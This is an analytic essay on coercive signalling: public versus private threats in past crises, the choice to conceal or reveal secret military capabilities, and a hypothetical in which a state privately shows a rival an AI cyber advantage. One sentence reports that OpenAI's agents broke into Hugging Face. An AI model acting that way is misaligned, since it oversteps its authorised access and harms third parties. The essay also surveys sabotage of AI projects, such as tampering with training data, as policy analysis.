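The analysis can credit a Soviet statement with influencing the White House even if no White House paper mentions it. If private threats and White House concern rose in the same week, for example, the analysis assumes that the threats helped to cause the concern. But the concern could also have led to the threats, because a worried administration may tell its ambassadors to request more meetings, at which Soviet officials repeat their threats. The results were largely unchanged when the analysis used signals from the week before,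 so this reverse influence is less likely to be the whole explanation. A common cause also remains possible, such as a new Western plan for Berlin that provoked Soviet protests and several weeks of argument in Washington.

The way private statements reached Washington is a more serious difficulty. American diplomats wrote the telegrams for the same government whose opinions Katagiri and Min were measuring. After meeting a Soviet official, a diplomat reports what he thinks his superiors need to know, which removes much of the noise, while the broadcast service translated everything it could. Part of the advantage of private words may therefore come from the embassy staff who selected and summarised them, though a government receiving a private threat would normally have that help.

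A White House paper could also count as evidence of concern because it repeated a private threat. For example, one of the draft's examples of how leaders perceived Soviet resolve is a record of what Khrushchev said in August 1961 about going to war. Someone in the White House thought the conversation worth recording, but the passage does not show whether anyone believed him. Officials could read Khrushchev's public speeches in the newspaper, so they did not need to record them. The documents are therefore better evidence of what the White House paid attention to than of what it found credible.

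The Berlin case also favours private words because the sender was the Soviet Union. Its government controlled the press and held no competitive elections, so its public statements may have carried smaller audience costs than an American president's. This is less certain because Weeks found that threats by single-party states did about as well as those by democracies, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. But Americans had watched him abandon his first public ultimatum without apparent harm. The Berlin figures cannot show how Moscow would have judged a public threat from Kennedy.

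Public and private messages were often parts of the same campaign. According to the Wilson Center, Khrushchev's speech of 10 November 1958 was the prelude to his letter of 27 November to the Western powers, in which he set the six-month limit. He used the speech to warn Western governments of trouble before stating his demands in the letter. An analysis that assesses each signal separately cannot easily measure how much the speech made the letter more convincing, or how much the letter clarified the speech. Katagiri and Min suggest studying the order of such messages, since a government may use a private message to tell its adversary which of its public statements to take seriously.

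Of the 91 actions in the study, 81 were cases in which Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys and transports. The average effect of an action is therefore mainly the effect of a modest step, holding up trucks on the road to Berlin. A larger step, such as massing troops, might have had a much greater effect. Newspapers may also have been more likely to report incidents that alarmed officials, which would make the actions in the sample seem more alarming than actions in general.

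Some of these problems bias the comparison towards private words and others may bias it towards actions, but none explains why private words would have any effect at all. If Soviet officials could bluff privately without penalty, the White House should have learned to disregard their private threats. It had many chances to learn this over nearly six years, yet its concern still rose when senior Soviet officials made such threats. This is good evidence that officials don't treat private diplomacy as worthless, even if its advantage over public speech remains uncertain.

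### Asking citizens and legislators

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), by Makito Takei, reached a different ranking using a survey of 1,203 US citizens. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary cases whose features all vary randomly at the same time, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Respondents judged how likely a country was to stand firm in an international crisis. Both kinds of threat raised their estimates, public threats slightly more than private ones.

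The effect of a public threat also depended on domestic conditions in the country that made it. Takei tested whether it mattered if the citizens were hawkish or the leader unpopular. The result is evidence that respondents were thinking about the leader's position at home, as audience-cost theory requires, because these conditions should make no difference if public threats impressed people merely by sounding more formal. The later experiment by Takei and colleagues could not separate the effect of the leader's position at home from that of the country's international reputation.

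The survey and the Berlin documents disagree less than their rankings suggest. In both, private threats had some effect, which is hard to explain if they are cheap talk. The two differ over a fairly small gap between public and private words, and the conditions were very different. As in Tomz's experiment on empty threats, the conjoint respondents read a short description of an imaginary crisis. The public threat did not have to compete with thousands of other broadcasts, and no minister contradicted it the next day. The conjoint experiment therefore removed the noise that Katagiri and Min argue makes public threats ineffective.

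Both rankings could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a public threat raises an official's estimate of the chance of war by 12 points if he notices it and understands that it is serious, while a private one raises it by 10. If he notices 30% of public threats and 90% of private ones, the average public threat raises his estimate by 3.6 points and the average private one by 9. Public threats would then appear stronger in a survey that makes sure everyone notices them, but weaker in an archival study. A leader could close the gap by making a public threat that nobody could miss, as Kennedy did over Cuba in 1962.

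Officials may differ from citizens in other ways. They have often dealt with the person making the threat and remember what he did last time. They can compare his words with intelligence reports, and they know from their own work the consequences of sending a false message through an ambassador. Experience can also make them less responsive to new signals. Takei and colleagues cite a 2014 book in which Yarhi-Milo found that experienced leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. They also cite an experiment by Quek in which determined players were more likely to pay for a signal, but paying did not make recipients more likely to believe their threats.

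Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested whether politicians interpret costly signals as theory predicts. They ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and compared the results with those from the public. Both politicians and citizens saw a leader as more resolved when his signals tied his hands or sank costs. Politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

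This is better evidence for costly signals than the Cuban case, where Khrushchev seems to have given little thought to Kennedy's audience costs. Legislators can see the force of a public commitment when asked to consider one. But the finding doesn't show where a private threat would rank, and an official in a crisis has to notice the signal without a researcher pointing it out. The result also means that the same threat can persuade one government but not its successor, if the two see the world differently.

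The Israeli results make it less likely that citizens and officials reason about threats in entirely different ways. Takei and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Kertzer and others, in which findings about resolve from an American public sample largely held for Knesset members. The disagreement between Berlin and the conjoint experiment may therefore be due more to the setting than to who was judging. This is hard to test with surveys of politicians, because few take part. If a researcher divides 90 legislators into two equal groups and they split about evenly on a yes-or-no question, the groups must differ by about 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With 1,200 citizens, 6 points would be enough. A gap as small as the one between public and private threats in the American survey could easily go undetected among legislators.

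### The warning to Russia in 2022

The United States warned Russia both publicly and privately against using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. On 21 September 2022, President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation and said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal to defend its territory, and that he was not bluffing. Four days later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in television interviews that any Russian use of nuclear weapons would bring "catastrophic consequences" for Russia. He said that the administration had also told Russian officials this privately, at very high levels, and had spelled out the consequences in more detail, which he did not give in public.

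Sullivan tied Biden's hands a little by announcing the private warning. Americans did not know exactly what the president had threatened, but they would have noticed if Russia had used a nuclear weapon and he had done nothing. Keeping the details private spared Putin from answering a specific ultimatum in front of Russians. The Russian government had a plain message and a public sign that the White House stood behind it. Sullivan's words also reached Ukraine, the NATO allies and China, and the administration may have wanted to reassure or influence them as much as it wanted to influence Russia.

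On 27 October Putin said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. In mid-November William Burns, the director of the CIA, met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara. The White House confirmed the meeting and said that Burns was there to convey the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Burns later said he thought that both Naryshkin and Putin had understood how serious the issue was. His account is some evidence, though from the person who delivered the warning, that the Russians received it and did not misread it.

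Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but this is only weak evidence that the warning worked. Suppose an observer first thinks it equally likely that the warning removed all risk of nuclear use and that it made no difference. If the risk without a warning was 10%, seeing no nuclear use should raise his confidence that the warning worked only from 50% to 53%. Even if the risk was 50%, it should rise only to 67%. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in the autumn of 2022, and a higher risk would make the outcome more informative, but he was describing an American judgement of Russian intentions.

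Putin had other reasons for restraint. A nuclear strike might have gained Russia little on the battlefield, and it would have angered countries whose trade and goodwill Russia needed. In early November the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons or threats to use them. Russia then withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson without the rout that might have tempted Putin to escalate. To judge what the American warning added, historians would need Russian papers like the White House papers from the Berlin crisis. Such papers might show whether Putin seriously considered a nuclear strike, and whether he took more notice of what Sullivan said on television or of the details the Americans gave him in private.

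## Showing a capability and showing the will to use it

When the United States warned Russia in 2022 not to use nuclear weapons, Putin had little reason to doubt that American forces could do Russia great harm, so he could only doubt whether Biden would order them to. With other threats, an adversary is also unsure about capability, particularly if the threat depends on a weapon it has never seen.

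Audience costs can reduce doubts about resolve, because a leader whose citizens will punish a retreat has more reason to fight. But the threat of punishment doesn't make the leader's weapons more likely to work. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as capability multiplied by will and by the adversary's belief in both. Suppose an adversary sees a 90% chance that a leader would use a new weapon and a 20% chance that it works. The adversary then sees an 18% chance of harm. A public pledge that made the leader certain to use the weapon would raise this only to 20%, while proof that the weapon works would raise it to 90%.

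A public threat can be some indirect evidence of capability, since a leader would hesitate to risk his career on a weapon he knew to be useless. But he may wrongly believe that the weapon works. Holmes points out that a weapon kept so secret that its users never practise with it may perform badly or not work at all.

### Evidence an adversary can check

A government that doesn't have a weapon cannot show it working, so a real demonstration is convincing even if the government would face no penalty for lying. The adversary only needs a way to check what it sees, such as choosing the target of a test or measuring the result with its own instruments. It doesn't need to know anything about the other leader's voters. Publicity may help expose a faked test, because outside experts can examine it, but a real test can be just as convincing to a few officials who see it in private.

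A government can therefore make a private disclosure, showing a capability to one adversary's government but not to the public or other states. However, the adversary can then prepare against what it has seen.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish ordinary weapons from clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an adversary knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns that it exists. But the United States has reportedly used cyber and electronic methods to disable North Korean missiles, and North Korea could fix the flaws these methods exploited if it knew what they were. A state that keeps such a capability secret cannot deter anyone with it. If the state only claims to have the capability, the adversary will probably not believe it, and proving the claim may reveal enough for the adversary to counter the capability.

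Proving a capability can also reveal more than the owner intends. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, warns that when a technology is closely integrated with a country's other forces and its economy, demonstrating compliance with an agreement could expose other capabilities. A demonstration meant to impress an adversary carries the same risk.

Revealing a secret weapon is a poor signal of resolve, even though the lost surprise is a sunk cost, because surprise is valuable mainly to a government that expects to fight. If surprise would be worth 30 in a war, a government with a 90% chance of fighting loses 27 on average by giving it up, while one with a 10% chance loses only 3. The government less willing to fight loses less, which is the opposite of what a costly signal requires. The disclosure may therefore convince an adversary that the weapon works without making it any surer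 that the government would use it.

### Why a strong state may feign weakness

In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea, and Washington had to judge whether China would intervene. China had issued threats through its press and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, but it had made no obvious preparations for war. In late November the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid during the day and had orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

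China had good reason to let the Americans see its army if it wanted to stop them without fighting. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explains why a strong state might hide its strength. In his model, one state demands a share of a prize and a second state accepts or refuses. A refusal leads to war, and the second state decides whether to make extra preparations for it. Only the first state knows whether it is strong or weak.

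In an invented example, the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 5, and preparing costs the second state another 10. A weak first state would win 20% of wars against an unprepared opponent and 15% against a prepared one. A strong first state would win 90% and 60%. Preparing therefore gains the second state 5 against a weak opponent, less than the 10 it costs, and 30 against a strong one.

In general, preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the first state is strong exceeds (k − w) / (s − w), where k is the cost of preparing, w is the gain from preparing against a weak state and s is the gain from preparing against a strong one. In the example, this threshold is 5/25, or 20%.

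The model has several possible outcomes. In one of them, a weak state always demands 39, while a strong state sometimes demands 75 and sometimes pretends to be weak:

| Demand | Chance of refusal | Opponent in the war that follows | Average result for a strong state | Average result for a weak state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 88% | Prepared | 57 | 18 |
| 39 | 40% | Unprepared | 57 | 29 |

A large demand reveals that a state is strong, because a weak state would not risk a war against a prepared opponent. A large demand brings better terms if the second state gives way, but a harder war if it refuses. A strong state does equally well on average with the small demand, which brings it only 39 if the second state accepts but a surprise war worth 85 if it refuses. If the second state initially thinks that strength and weakness are equally likely, a strong state makes the small demand a quarter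 of the time. After a small demand, the second state therefore believes there is a 20% chance that its opponent is strong, which is too low to make it prepare.

Slantchev finds less deception when surprise is more valuable, the reverse of what one might expect. If preparing reduced a strong state's chance of winning to 50% instead of 60%, the second state would prepare at a lower level of suspicion. The strong state would then feign weakness only about 17% of the time.

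In Kurizaki's model of private threats, secrecy helps only by making it easier for the target to concede, so a strong sender gains nothing by seeming weak. In Slantchev's model, secrecy also makes a war easier to win, so a strong sender may have reason to hide its strength. A government therefore can't assume that an adversary that hasn't shown its strength is weak. Slantchev adds that open debate may put democracies at a disadvantage if it reveals their leaders' resolve. Their threats would be more credible, but a target that believed a threat might prepare for war instead of conceding.

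The Korean case is more useful as an illustration of the model than as a test of it. Slantchev acknowledges that his account leaves out the complex domestic politics of both countries, and that by November China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. In that case, China gave up little by hiding its army. Some scholars think China wanted to fight anyway, which would mean it faced no dilemma, but Slantchev disputes this.

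*Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) presents a model in which strong states prove their strength by deliberately reducing their combat effectiveness, because they can fight better under a handicap than weak states can. Revealing a secret weapon could be such a handicap for a state that has other ways to win.

### When governments reveal secret capabilities

In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) argue that a state's decision to reveal a capability or keep it secret depends on whether the state could replace it and how well the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. It made sense to keep the programme secret because the United States had no obvious substitute for it and the Soviets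 could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique. Changing procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air-defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

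The usefulness of a disclosure also depends on its timing. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast about the article, Long says that a state in a major war will simply use what it has. In a crisis, a disclosure may persuade the adversary to back down, but the adversary can then fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. The disclosure is of limited use unless the state can make its gains permanent. Long thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence which forces an adversary builds.

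His main example is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at finding them. The tracking was also one of the few sources of warning of a major Soviet attack. American officials guarded the secret closely because they feared the Soviets would build quieter submarines if they found out.

The United States kept its ability to track Soviet submarines secret from the public, but Moscow learned of it from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, and his accomplices. The Soviets began to build missiles with a much longer range, so that their submarines could stay near home under the protection of other Soviet forces. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to track the submarines. In effect, the spies had made a private disclosure that Washington never intended. The Soviets could prepare without publicity,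 and Washington got nothing in return because it did not know about the disclosure.

The spies may not fully explain the change in Soviet strategy. Holmes notes that the early submarines had to sail close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. In his view, better missiles also allowed the Soviet navy to follow a long-standing preference for defence.

By the 1980s the United States had regained much of its advantage, and officials doubted that the Soviets could build truly quiet submarines even if they knew how the Americans found them. Navy leaders now spoke openly about the capability, including in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial power, and to show them that it was too high to climb. Long thinks this worked fairly well, but the effect of the testimony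 is hard to separate from that of the submarine hunting itself, which the Soviets could also observe.

A government may sometimes want its adversary to respond. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* suggests revealing a capability so that a competitor spends money on defences against something it only partly understands.

A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States reportedly let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, but gave them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Hiding the technology protects the weapon, but it also makes the claim harder for an adversary to check.

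### Public and private disclosure compared

Both kinds of disclosure can convince an adversary that a weapon works, but they have different effects on everyone else.

| | Public disclosure | Private disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | The adversary, citizens, allies and other rivals | The adversary's government and anyone it tells |
| Who can prepare | All rivals | The adversary and any partners it warns |
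| Who can concede without humiliation | The adversary, only if it has another explanation for giving way | The adversary, if the concession doesn't reveal the pressure behind it |
| Whether allies are reassured | Yes, if they trust the owner to use the weapon in their defence | Not unless the owner tells them separately |

Disclosing a capability privately to an adversary does little to preserve a military advantage over that adversary, which usually has the most reason to prepare. It mainly keeps the secret from other rivals. A country with only one serious rival would therefore gain little military protection from private disclosure, though the privacy could still make it easier for that rival to concede.

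A target may also worry about its reputation abroad. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that targets refuse demands partly because giving in would harm their reputations. Militarily strong challengers are more likely to underestimate this harm, so they offer too little compensation or demand too much. Sechser illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. If other states never learn why a target gave way, they have less reason to think they can pressure it too. But the state that made the disclosure will know, and the target may fear that state most.

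Having allies gives a government reasons to disclose a capability publicly. Holmes argues that displays of strength can attract allies and keep existing ones, because states tend to side with likely winners. A government could brief its allies in private, but this would increase the risk of leaks. Long notes that allies often have unequal access to sensitive capabilities, which makes it hard for them to plan together. Allies who discovered a secret disclosure to an enemy might also suspect a deal at their expense. Kennedy worried about this when he agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey.

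### The promise to hold back

A target may believe that the threatener can and will attack, but still refuse to comply because it expects an attack either way. Suppose the target would lose 60 by conceding and 80 in a war, and is certain that refusing would mean war. If conceding would prevent the war, it should concede. But if it sees more than a 25% chance of being attacked even after conceding, its expected loss from conceding is more than 80 (the 60 it gives up, plus more than a quarter of 80), so it does better to refuse.

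Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever makes a threat more credible makes the promise not to punish less credible. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and highly credible threats can fail for this reason, and uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme to show how assurances can help.

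Showing a weapon that the target cannot counter may make this dilemma worse, because the owner will still have the weapon after the target complies and could use it to demand more. If the target can fix the weakness that the weapon exploits within a few months, it has less to fear from conceding, but it also has a reason to delay until it has done so.

Privacy also makes the promise harder to believe. A leader who breaks a private promise, like one who bluffs in private, may avoid punishment at home and distrust abroad. A public promise would put his reputation at risk, but it would also reveal the threat that came with it. If he broke a private promise, the target could publish it, but the target would already have conceded.

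The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains that a threatener promises not to harm the target if the target complies. Research on costly concealment, which is about governments that profess friendship, helps the target only a little in judging this promise. Yoder and Spaniel argue that a government must monitor its officials and restrict their communication to keep hostile plans secret, and that doing so can make its policies much worse. A target that has complied could therefore be somewhat reassured if it sees no preparations for an attack, provided the threatener is bad at keeping secrets.

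The same argument does not apply directly to hidden weapons. Green and Long show that so few people in the United States know about some secret weapons programmes that commanders and policymakers struggle to include them in their plans. In war games, participants may have to take it on trust that a secret weapon exists and will work, and one wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". But peaceful and hostile governments both accept these drawbacks of secrecy, so a target learns little about a government's intentions by discovering that it has hidden a weapon, or by seeing that it has shown none.

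## Telling one adversary privately about an AI advantage

Suppose a state leads its rivals in artificial intelligence for cyber operations, which involve breaking into an opponent's computer networks to spy on or damage them. It privately shows this capability to one rival's government and demands that the rival cancel a missile sale to a third country. The rival has to judge whether the capability is real and whether the leading state would use it. It will also consider whether it could give in quietly and whether it could protect itself before the lead fades.

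A brief search found no documented case of a government privately telling an adversary about an AI advantage. That is only weak evidence that none has done so, since both governments would have reasons to keep a successful threat secret. Any account of how such a threat would work is therefore an inference from older crises and bargaining models.

Researchers at CSET, a centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, made a start in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) by applying Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI. They advised governments to consider whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it and through which channel. Their case studies cover military autonomy, democratic values in AI and companies' releases of language models.

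### When two beliefs are enough

In the earlier example of a private threat, the target lost 60 by conceding and 80 if the sender attacked, so it conceded if it thought the chance of an attack was above 0.75. We can use the same figures here, with the rival losing 60 by cancelling the missile sale and 80 from a cyberattack on its power grid. It loses the 80 only if the leading state orders the attack and the attack works.

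If the rival puts a probability of 0.9 on the capability and 0.9 on its use, the chance of harm is 0.81, and it concedes. If it lowers only the probability of use, to 0.8, the chance of harm falls to 0.72, and it refuses. Perfect proof that the weapon works would then raise the chance of harm to 0.80, which is enough. But if the rival put the probability of use below 0.75, no demonstration of the weapon alone could make it concede.

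Multiplying the two numbers assumes the beliefs are independent, but a leader who knows that his weapon works is probably more willing to order an attack than one who doubts it. If the rival thought an attack, once ordered, was 94% rather than 90% likely to work, a 0.8 chance of use would be just enough. The case with two beliefs of 0.9 is safer, because two events that each have a 0.9 chance must occur together at least 80% of the time, even if they are not independent.

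The calculation also assumes that the rival loses nothing from a failed attack. But even a failed attack could force the rival to shut down part of its grid while engineers searched for intruders. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.8, the rival would concede if its loss from a failed attack exceeded 30.

### What the rival already knows

The rival would know something about the capability before the private meeting, because AI companies publish much about what their models can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold and was the first model it had placed at that level.

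A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a user's computer once a well-protected browser opened a single file.

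These are a company's tests of its own product, and an impressive result is good for business. But the designation also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

A private demonstration would still be useful, because an attack on a browser in a laboratory does not prove that the leading state could shut down a foreign power grid. The state could address that doubt by leaving a harmless file on a server the rival chooses.

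Older cyber weapons often depended on a single flaw, so proving that one worked could make it useless. A state whose AI model keeps finding flaws can reveal one and look for others. Green and Long argue that a state can more safely reveal what it can replace, which would favour showing an AI capability, at least while the rival has no similar model to find and repair its own flaws first.

### Companies and the limits of secrecy

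A government cannot keep its AI lead secret if a company announces the underlying model within a day. The government can still hide what its own agencies have added to the model, which networks they have entered, and what it has demanded of the rival. But the rival's citizens and its missile customer would also know about the model, so they might suspect pressure if the missile sale collapsed without a good explanation.

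The rival may also doubt that the government controls the capability. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the people who maintain the software. Their repairs will presumably protect the rival along with everyone else, so a government that had hoped to use those flaws would no longer be able to.

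But foreign officials may not distinguish sharply between a company and its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research by Xiao on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way would more readily believe that Washington could use OpenAI's model. It might also blame Washington for a break-in that the government neither ordered nor knew about.

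Governments also publish evaluations of their rivals' models. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI, UK AISI and CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest models with strong cyber abilities. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it beat the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and set a record among models that anyone can download. A Chinese official could learn from such reports roughly how large the gap is between released models, but not what either government has built in secret.

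### Whether the leading state would use it

Once the rival believes that the weapon works, the leading state may still have to raise the rival's estimate of the probability that it will use the weapon from 0.8 to 0.9. A private threat creates no immediate audience cost, and demonstrating the weapon is poor evidence of resolve.

Older crises give some reason to think private messages could help. American officials took notice of Soviet threats over Berlin, and Russia changed its expectations after Germany's guarded message in 1876. But both concerned interests that everyone knew were important. A threat to black out cities over a missile sale would be harder to believe, however well the weapon worked, because the harm seems out of proportion to the issue.

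A leader might find it easier to order a cyberattack than an invasion, since a cyberattack puts few of his own soldiers at risk and he may be able to deny it. The rival would therefore think an attack more likely. The rival's ability to retaliate would make an attack seem less likely, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons and might treat a blackout as the start of a war.

A lead of some months in cyber tools is far short of what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all kinds of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state with a decisive advantage could make credible threats while sacrificing almost nothing, because its opponent would have a vanishingly small chance of winning a war. Patell and Guest stress that AI may never give any state such an advantage, and that the attacker would have to reduce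 the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

### The promise not to ask for more

A larger lead also makes it harder for the rival to believe that conceding will end the matter. With both beliefs at 0.9, the rival expects to lose 64.8 by refusing and 60 by conceding. It therefore does better to refuse if it sees more than a 6% chance of being attacked even after it cancels the sale. In the earlier example, the target was certain that refusing would bring an attack, so it could tolerate a 25% chance. When a threat is only just credible enough, the promise not to attack after a concession must be very reliable.

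Patell and Guest study how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Although they write about reassurance rather than coercion, two of the difficulties they describe would also affect the promise in this scenario. First, a penalty that seems large today may seem small once AI has made a state much stronger. Second, intentions can change. The same people may want more when they can get more, or new people may take office, so a rival might believe the president who made the promise and still worry about his successor.

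Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk. Public assurances may not be much more credible, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. However, Patell and Guest also cite a survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. They think these costs would probably be too small to make a promise credible when the gains from breaking it are enormous, though they do not expect the costs to vanish.

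They see more promise in having the state place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise and get back otherwise. The deposit must be worth more to the state than breaking the promise. That may be impossible if the prize is world domination, but the stakes in a dispute over missiles are smaller. If a second round of coercion would gain the leading state 30, a deposit worth 40 would deter it. But somebody has to hold the deposit, and a third party would learn about the threat or at least guess that there had been one.

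Some promises would limit the AI itself, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a developer's model should behave. Patell and Guest consider this a useful signal even if people could get around it, but they point out that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also need to know that there was no secret model without the restriction. In the missile dispute, such a promise would contradict the threat, because a model that truly refused to attack other countries would be useless for coercion.

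### Giving way quietly

The rival could cancel the missile sale and blame a production fault or a quarrel over payment. In the Alaska dispute, British ministers could similarly present their concession as a tribunal's decision. This suggests that the leading state should ask for something the rival might plausibly have done for other reasons. Dismantling a naval base would be much harder to explain away.

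The threat also has to stay secret. Suppose exposure would add 25 to the rival's loss from conceding. With both beliefs at 0.9, the rival gains only 4.8 by conceding instead of refusing, so a 20% chance of exposure is enough to make it refuse. Officials and intelligence officers on both sides would know about the threat and could expose it. If the demonstration used a commercial model, some of the company's engineers might also know.

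A leak could hurt the rival more than the leading state, which might be content for the world to learn that its rival had given way. Once the leading state has the concession, it also has less reason to protect the secret. The rival can foresee this, so it may ask for a secret concession in return that would embarrass the leading state if revealed. Both sides would then have a reason to stay silent. The Soviet Union received such a concession in Kennedy's private assurance about the missiles in Turkey.

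### How quickly the lead could fade

The rival may prefer to stall until it has caught up or repaired its networks. There is no public estimate of how far one government's secret cyber tools lag behind another's, but researchers have estimated the gap between leading closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that these models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's general capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, the gap seems to be shrinking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed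 models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

A lag of this length suggests that the rival could soon obtain something like the model it had seen, then search its own systems for the flaws that the leading state's model had found. The leading state could still be ahead after four or seven months, because its own models would improve as well. These estimates are averages for released models, so a government with early access to an unreleased one, or with secret tools of its own, could be further ahead.

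The rival can defend itself without catching up completely, by disconnecting important machines from the internet, replacing old software and keeping spare equipment ready. Suppose both beliefs begin at 0.9 and these measures reduce the chance of a successful attack by 3 percentage points a month. The chance of harm is still 0.756 after two months, but after three it is 0.729, and the rival no longer has reason to concede. The leading state would therefore have to set a deadline within about two months. A short deadline may make its threat clearer, but it leaves the rival less time to arrange a concession that looks voluntary.

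The rival could also cancel the sale now and revive it once its networks were safer. A short lead is therefore more useful for obtaining a concession the rival cannot reverse, such as the release of a prisoner, than for changing its policy for years.

To preserve the US lead in AI, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If he is right, a chip shortage could limit how widely China can use its models, even when they are only months behind. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security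 Council official, thinks China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. If China does believe this, it has good reason to delay.

### Theft, sabotage and pre-emption

Trager's work on older crises suggests that a credible private threat can lead its target to prepare for conflict instead of conceding. With AI, the target could also attack the project behind the threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

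They describe a ladder of responses:

1. A state begins with espionage, reading developers' messages and learning how the project works.
2. It turns to covert sabotage, for example by using an insider to tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or nearby power plants through their computers.
4. It bombs the data centres or their power supply.
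5. It threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Stealing the model would help the rival more than almost anything else. If the rival copied the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, it could run the model itself and find out how well the capability worked. It could also use the model to look for its own weaknesses. A private disclosure might encourage theft by showing the rival's spies what to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues think that American companies could not realistically keep out a superpower's spies without years of effort and the loss of much of their workforce. They write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies.

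Sabotage can make sense for the rival even when it is more likely to fail than succeed. Suppose the rival loses 10 from retaliation whether or not the attempt works, and a failed attempt is certain to bring the cyberattack, from which it loses 80. Sabotage then has a smaller expected loss than conceding if its chance of success is above 37.5%. If the rival loses 40 from retaliation instead, the chance must be above 75%. The leading state can therefore discourage sabotage by making retaliation more certain or more severe, even if it cannot make its data centres much safer.

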